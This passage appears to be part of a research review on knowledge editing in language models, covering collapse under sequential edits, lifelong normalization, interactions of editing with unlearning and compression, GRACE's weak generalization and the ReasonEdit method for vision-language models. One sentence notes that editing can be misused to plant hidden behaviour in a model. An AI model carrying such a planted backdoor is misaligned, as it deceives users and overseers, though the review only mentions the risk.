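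On WikiBigEdit, with one fact per update, ENCORE collapsed at around 25,000 edits. At 32,541 edits, its average score was 3.8 out of 100, compared with 63.5 when Liu, Zhu and colleagues added NAS. This test was harsher than the one in the ENCORE paper, where the 10,000 edits were made in batches of 100, so the weights changed only 100 times.

Batching may also explain why reported limits for the same editor differ so much. After 10,000 batched edits from the ZsRE dataset, MEMIT scored 96 for edit success on Llama-3 8B, slightly above ENCORE's 93. After 19,086 edits made one at a time, MEMIT scored about 1. The longer run accounts for some of this difference, but the number of separate weight changes probably matters more.

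### Why some editors last for hundreds of thousands of edits

UltraEdit and StableEdit use a method called lifelong normalization. They compute a gradient for each edit, which shows how the output of the edited matrix should change. Before using the gradient, they subtract the average of all gradients so far and divide by their typical spread.

*More Edits, More Stable* explains why this works. Subtracting the average removes the change that all edits share, leaving mostly what is specific to each one. Updates for unrelated facts then point in nearly perpendicular directions, and their size stays bounded. Together, 5,000 updates of equal size would move a matrix 5,000 times as far as one update if they all pointed the same way, but only about 71 times as far if they were perpendicular to each other.

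Early edits can help later ones because they improve the estimates of the average and spread. In one experiment, an editor did better on the second half of a sequence when it had also made the edits in the first half. StableEdit therefore starts with practice edits, which helped even when they came from an unrelated medical dataset.

After 20,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Mistral 7B, StableEdit's edit success was 78.9 with normalization and 39.1 without it. The unedited model also scored 39.1, so the edits made without normalization had taught the model nothing. MEMIT fails differently, by destroying abilities the model already had.

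The theory partly assumes the stability it is meant to explain. Its main results require the gradients' average and spread to settle as editing continues, which is likely only if the updates are already stable. Estimates of both did settle in the experiments, so the assumption is plausible, but the proof doesn't guarantee stability for every stream of edits.

Normalization also seems to work less well without batches. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues edited one CounterFact fact at a time on Llama-3 8B, UltraEdit's final edit success score was 60.1, compared with 98.0 for their own editor. On ZsRE, their editor again scored higher on edited facts, but UltraEdit preserved unrelated answers much better, scoring 50.3 against 32.2.

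*The Labyrinth and the Thread* (2026) questions whether long runs of edits need elaborate constraints. It proves that, for AlphaEdit's objective and a broader class of objectives, editing in sequence is formally equivalent to making all the edits at once. Yet AlphaEdit collapsed in the *Norm Anchors* tests. Both results could be right if the equivalence assumes fixed target activations, since a real run searches for each target in a model that earlier edits have already changed.

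Stability doesn't solve the problem of implied facts. On a benchmark of questions that combine several facts, the *Norm Anchors* editor had 17.5% accuracy after 3,000 edits, when AlphaEdit was close to zero, but its accuracy never reached 20% during the run.

### Editing, compressing and unlearning in the same model

A company might correct some facts in a model, remove dangerous knowledge and then compress the model to run on a phone. Kolbeinsson and colleagues call such changes interventions and tested 417 combinations of them, mainly on Llama-3 8B. They edited facts in batches of 50, using MEMIT, LoRA or ordinary finetuning.

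For compression, they used pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero, and quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. For unlearning, they used three methods:

- Gradient ascent trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely.
- Gradient difference does the same while training the model to keep its predictions on other text.
- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) disturbs the model's activations when the input concerns the unwanted topic.

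They tested unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge. Successful unlearning lowers accuracy to 25%, the level of random guessing.

Each pair of interventions can happen in two orders. Suppose $\kappa_{AB}$ is the score on some test when A comes first, and $\kappa_{BA}$ is the score when B comes first. With fixed settings, the two measures are

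$$\text{order-free error}=1-\max(\kappa_{AB},\kappa_{BA})$$

$$\text{order sensitivity}=|\kappa_{AB}-\kappa_{BA}|$$

Order-free error is the gap between a perfect score and the score from the better order, and order sensitivity is how much the score depends on the order. The paper's printed formula for order-free error has a minimum instead of a maximum. This must be a mistake, because the text describes the measure as best-case error and a minimum is incompatible with the paper's results.

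LoRA editing combined with gradient ascent shows this, with an order-free error of 0.00 and an order sensitivity of 1.0 for edit success. If the error is calculated from the maximum score across the two orders, these values mean that one order scored 1 and the other 0. The values would be incompatible if it were calculated from the minimum, because an error of zero would require both orders to score 1, making the sensitivity zero. The successful order was presumably to unlearn first, because gradient ascent tends to destroy other knowledge along with its target.

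The table converts the two measures back into edit success, with the better order first.

| | Finetuning | MEMIT | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.53 | 1.00 / 0.44 |
| RMU | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

RMU combines well with all three editors. Edits survive in either order, and WMDP accuracy falls to 28% or 29% in the better order. Gradient difference can work just as well, but only if the user picks the right order. RMU may do well partly because the edited facts had little to do with the hazardous topics. Correcting a fact in the field the model is supposed to forget would be a harder test.

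Compression weakened both editing and unlearning, and its effect varied by method. With LoRA edits and 4-bit quantization, edit success was 1.00 when a method called AWQ was applied before editing and 0.92 when it was applied after. GPTQ, another quantization method, worked better after editing, with edit success of 0.58 compared with 0.21 when it was applied first. Edits generally survived better when pruning came first, whereas unlearning with RMU worked better before pruning. For a model that needs unlearning, pruning and editing, that is therefore probably the best order.

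Developers could easily miss these effects if they checked only MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined MEMIT with a pruning method called Wanda, edit success was 0.95 in one order and 0.71 in the other, but the MMLU scores were the same to two decimal places. When they combined LoRA with gradient ascent, every edit failed in one of the two orders. MMLU accuracy was poor in both orders, at 36% and 29%, and developers could not have inferred the failure from that seven-point gap.

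Most of the patterns also held on Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B, but the results of combining editing and compression varied more between models. The experiments did not include GRACE. Because compression changes a model's activations, it could move questions outside the radius of their stored keys, so a GRACE codebook might need rebuilding after compression.

### Using an editor to unlearn

An editor can also do the unlearning itself if the new answer is a refusal, such as "I don't know". Weak generalization would then be a more serious problem than usual, because a rewording that the edit misses would make the model reveal what it was supposed to forget, rather than just give an outdated name for a company's boss. GRACE would only hide the knowledge, because it leaves the original weights intact and anyone with access to the codebook could delete the entry. Editors that rewrite weights avoid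 that weakness, but a topic as broad as biosecurity could require thousands of edits, which brings back the problem of norm growth.

Editing can also be misused to plant hidden behaviour in a model, as a paper that Hartvigsen co-wrote shows.

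## Getting one correction to cover related cases

GRACE avoids the damage that repeated weight changes cause, but its corrections often don't apply when the same question is worded differently. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured this in *WISE*, using Llama-2 7B and questions from ZsRE.

| Edits made with GRACE | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
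| 10 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The unedited model also scored 0.36 on this dataset. One correction therefore seems not to have improved the model's answers to reworded prompts, and a thousand corrections made them worse. WISE, the editor the paper introduces, still scored 0.72 for generalization after 1,000 edits, though its reliability had dropped to 0.77.

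Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model's activations don't reliably reflect similarity of meaning, so a reworded question isn't close to any stored key. That would explain the score of 0.36, because the model would then answer as it did before the edit, but it doesn't explain the 0.08, which is lower than the unedited model's score. GRACE is probably applying the wrong correction in that case, because the reworded question falls within the radius of another fact's key.

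*In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports collisions of this kind. When GRACE stored each of 507 test questions as an edit, it recalled 91.1% of the answers overall but none in two subject areas and 18% in a third. Questions built from the same template have similar activations, so later edits displaced earlier ones.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found a similar pattern with real errors. They took about 2,000 questions that each of three models had answered wrongly and compared seven editing methods. GRACE generally corrected the most answers to the original questions. But models edited with GRACE did worse than unedited ones on reworded, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed versions (which give the answer and ask for the subject). In-context editing was the only method that improved answers to these versions more than marginally.

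GRACE's locality was also below 40% on two of the three models, compared with a perfect score in *WISE*. The choice of locality questions probably explains the difference. Huang and colleagues ask about the subject of the edit. After correcting the name of OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, they ask who its chief executive is. Wang and colleagues take their questions from an unrelated dataset. GRACE may therefore protect distant facts much better than nearby ones.

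Some of GRACE's worst results may come from its settings. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.00 and a locality of 1.00 for GRACE on CounterFact, the scores it would get if no correction ever applied. By contrast, *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between activations, with a starting radius of 1.0. Under the usual definition, that radius covers every activation less than 90 degrees from the key.

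A codebook can still cover many rewordings. HoReN also uses one, but its retrieval method is designed to catch them. In a WikiBigEdit test from *HoReN*, with 1,000 edits to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HoReN scored 0.96 for reliability and 0.79 for generalization, while GRACE scored 0.63 and 0.07.

### Two ways to control how far an edit spreads

GRACE gives every new key the same starting radius, although some corrections should cover more inputs than others. *BalancEdit* (2025) presents an editor for vision-language models that learns a separate radius for each edit, using only the data in that edit. The editor finetunes one layer for each correction and uses the new weights only when an input falls within that correction's radius. The paper also introduces OKEDIT, a dataset for measuring the trade-off between generalization and locality, and reports that BalancEdit clearly outperformed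 earlier editors.

HYPE, the editor in *Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory*, uses relationships between facts to limit side effects. It represents these relationships in hyperbolic space, where room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. Hierarchies branch in a similar way, so this space can keep broad concepts and their many specific cases apart. HYPE also masks gradients to restrict which parameters an edit can change. It does well on the edited facts but less well on questions that combine several facts.

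In one example, HYPE changes Larry Knechtel's instrument from guitar to violin. The paper reports scores of 0.0192 for "violin" and 6.16 for "guitar" after the edit. These look like negative logarithms of probabilities, where lower means more likely, since a probability can't be greater than 1. If so, the edited model gave "violin" a probability of about 98% and "guitar" about 0.2%. The paper describes 0.0192 as a low probability and says that the old answer remains dominant, so on this reading the edit worked better than the paper suggests.

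### Storing the reasons as well as the answer

BalancEdit and HYPE control how widely a correction applies, but the user still supplies little more than a new answer. With ReasonEdit, the user also supplies the facts behind that answer. One example from Qiu and colleagues pairs a photograph of a woman carrying a stick on her shoulder with a question about what the stick is made of. The correct answer is bamboo. The explanation is that the stick looks firm but flexible, and that bamboo is a firm and flexible wood that commonly grows in Asia.

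ReasonEdit pairs each fact with a part of the image. The user can crop this part, or the editor can find it automatically. To find it, the editor divides the image into patches of several sizes and prompts the vision-language model to judge whether each patch shows the fact. Among the patches that get a "yes", it keeps the one that makes the fact most likely as a description of the image, plus the best of the smallest patches.

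The codebook then gets one entry for the answer and one for each pairing of a fact with a patch. Each entry's key is a numerical representation of the image and text together. ReasonEdit stores a plain sentence in each entry, whereas GRACE stores a vector that replaces an activation. ReasonEdit also merges entries whose keys are nearly identical, which cuts storage by about a fifth, to 24 to 28 kilobytes per edit.

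When a new question arrives, ReasonEdit finds the five nearest keys and puts their sentences in front of the question. It adds nothing if the nearest key is too far away. By default, the nearest key must be closer to the question than 99% of pairs of stored keys are to each other.

### Balancing image and text

This retrieval works only if related cases have similar representations. Qiu and colleagues found that a model's vision layers group inputs mainly by image, while its language layers group them mainly by text.

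Either bias leads to retrieval errors. If the representation is biased toward the image, a question about the woman's shoes would retrieve the facts about bamboo because the photograph is the same, and the original question with a slightly altered photograph might retrieve nothing useful. If it is biased toward the text, "What is the stick made of?" would retrieve the bamboo facts even for a photograph of a hockey stick, and a reworded question about the original photograph could fail to retrieve them.

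To measure these biases, Qiu and colleagues treat image-text pairs as points in a network, with stronger links between pairs whose representations are closer. They then calculate modularity, which measures how well the links match a chosen grouping of the points:

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{u,v}\left(A_{uv}-\frac{a_ua_v}{2m}\right)\mathbf{1}[g(u)=g(v)]$$

Here $A_{uv}$ is the strength of the link between points $u$ and $v$, $a_u$ is the total strength of all links to $u$, and $m$ is the total strength of all links in the network. The bracket compares each link's strength with the strength expected by chance. The last factor is 1 when both points are in the same group and 0 otherwise, so $Q$ is high when the strong links are mostly within groups.

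Grouping the points by image gives a score for image similarity, and grouping them by text gives one for text similarity. A joint grouping puts each image-text pair together with slightly altered copies of it. ReasonEdit uses the vision layer with the highest joint score and adds a representation of the text from a separate sentence encoder:

$$E(i,t)=\left[E_{\text{vision}}(i,t)\,;\;w\,E_{\text{text}}(t)\right]$$

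A larger weight $w$ makes the text count for more. Qiu and colleagues choose the $w$ that gives the highest harmonic mean of the image and text scores. The harmonic mean is low whenever either score is low.

Choosing the layer by its text score instead of its joint score lowered accuracy on reworded questions from 0.89 to 0.31 on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from Alibaba. The best settings were nearly the same for three image collections, so users probably wouldn't need to repeat the search for each new collection.

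### Two new tests of generalization

Qiu and colleagues introduce two tests for edits that come with explanations. One, *rationale generality*, is accuracy on questions about the supplied facts. After the bamboo correction, for example, the model might be asked which wood is both firm and flexible. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote these questions from the facts, and image generators made a new picture for each.

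*Chain-of-error generality* covers the facts that the model had missed. To find them, Qiu and colleagues asked the unedited model whether each fact was true of the original image and kept those it rejected. They then generated new scenes containing these facts and asked the original question again. For example, if the model hadn't recognised that the stick looked flexible, a new image might show a similar stick in a garden.

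The experiments used real errors by four vision-language models on FVQA and A-OKVQA, two datasets of questions about photographs that include explanations written by people. The table shows results for one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, after corrections to its 811 errors on FVQA. IKE is an editor that retrieves stored facts and adds them to the prompt.

| | Edited questions | Rewordings | Similar images | New images with missed facts | Questions about supplied facts | Locality |
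| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Finetuning | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| BalancEdit | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| IKE | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| GRACE | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| ReasonEdit | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

ReasonEdit scored 0.87 on questions about the supplied facts, only 0.11 above the unedited model, which already answered most of them correctly. Its gain was much larger on new images with missed facts, from 0.45 to 0.97, while GRACE reached only 0.54.

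GRACE did far better on rewordings here than in *WISE*, perhaps because the models only had to rank four answers. As with TAXI, this scoring can't show whether an edited model would produce the right answer without being given options.

Results were similar on the other three models, InstructBLIP-7B and two versions of Qwen3-VL. On FVQA, ReasonEdit scored 0.85 to 0.94 on rewordings, compared with 0.59 to 0.79 for GRACE, and 0.92 to 0.95 on new images with missed facts, compared with 0.56 to 0.60 for GRACE. Its locality was worse than GRACE's on InstructBLIP (0.86 against 0.99), equal on the smaller Qwen model and better on the larger one (0.95 against 0.86).

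The new tests favour an editor that stores sentences. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the supplied facts, so a model can often answer them by reading the retrieved entry. The images with missed facts come with the original question, so the text part of the key matches exactly. Even so, LLaVA scored 0.72 on these images with only answers in the codebook, compared with 0.82 with only facts and 0.98 with both.

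Facts without answers also corrected 81% of LLaVA's original errors. In those cases, the model could work out the answer from the explanation.

### Why BalancEdit did badly

BalancEdit's scores on Qwen3-VL-8B are hard to reconcile with the success its own paper reports. It scored 0.40 on similar images, below the unedited model's 0.47, and only 0.31 for locality. Hartvigsen co-wrote both the BalancEdit paper and the one reporting these scores, so careless reimplementation by a rival team isn't the obvious explanation.

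A harder test may be part of the reason. Half of the locality questions were worded much like the edited questions, so a correction could more easily affect them by mistake. The number of edits probably matters too. In a run of more than 5,000 edits on A-OKVQA, BalancEdit's locality dropped as the edits accumulated, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that its radius works well only for a small number of edits. ReasonEdit stayed stable in the same run, although GRACE had the best locality.

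### How different is this from RAG?

ReasonEdit is a form of RAG by the usual definition. It differs mainly in that its entries come from users' corrections, its keys combine text with parts of images, and, unlike the RAG system tested on WikiBigEdit, it doesn't have to retrieve anything.

IKE also puts retrieved facts in the prompt, so comparing it with ReasonEdit shows how much the search contributes. On LLaVA, IKE scored 0.79 on rewordings and 0.56 for locality when Qiu and colleagues gave it the same explanations, while ReasonEdit scored 0.97 and 0.91. Most of ReasonEdit's advantage therefore seems to come from finding the right entries and leaving out the wrong ones. The paper doesn't compare ReasonEdit with a modern RAG system built for images, which would be a stronger test.

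Storing text also seems to matter. With GRACE, the model never reads the explanations, and adding them didn't change GRACE's scores on LLaVA's rewordings or either new test. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found something similar with medical knowledge. Adding rationales to the edits raised ROME's average score by 8.4 percentage points and MEMIT's by 5.3 on a Llama model, but GRACE's scores barely changed.

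ReasonEdit also shares some of RAG's drawbacks. The search gets slower as the codebook grows, and the retrieved sentences make every affected prompt longer. But a user can read an entry and see what it will add to the prompt, which isn't possible with GRACE's vectors.

### From photographs to dermatology

ReasonEdit is close to what Hartvigsen, Alaa and Daneshjou proposed in their NIH-funded dermatology project. All three are co-authors of the paper, which introduces the method with a skin diagnosis. For example, a dermatologist who disagrees with the model could crop the lesion to show its irregular shape, crop the surrounding skin to show the patient's skin colour, and explain how these features lead to the right diagnosis. The paper acknowledges an NIH award, but it is unclear from the text whether this is the dermatology grant.

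The experiments, however, use general-purpose photographs and questions, so they don't show whether the method works in a clinic. A locality score of 0.91 means that the edits changed 9% of the tested answers that had previously been right. That might be tolerable for general questions, but it would be a serious problem for diagnoses.

Mistaken explanations are another risk. Qiu and colleagues tested this by adding random, irrelevant sentences to the explanations, up to 50%, with little effect. Replacing half the real facts with such sentences did more harm, lowering InstructBLIP's score on questions about the supplied facts from 0.87 to 0.77. But irrelevant sentences are fairly easy to handle, because a question about a skin lesion is unlikely to retrieve them. A dermatologist's mistake would more likely be a plausible but false statement about the lesion itself, which ReasonEdit would store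 and retrieve for similar patients.
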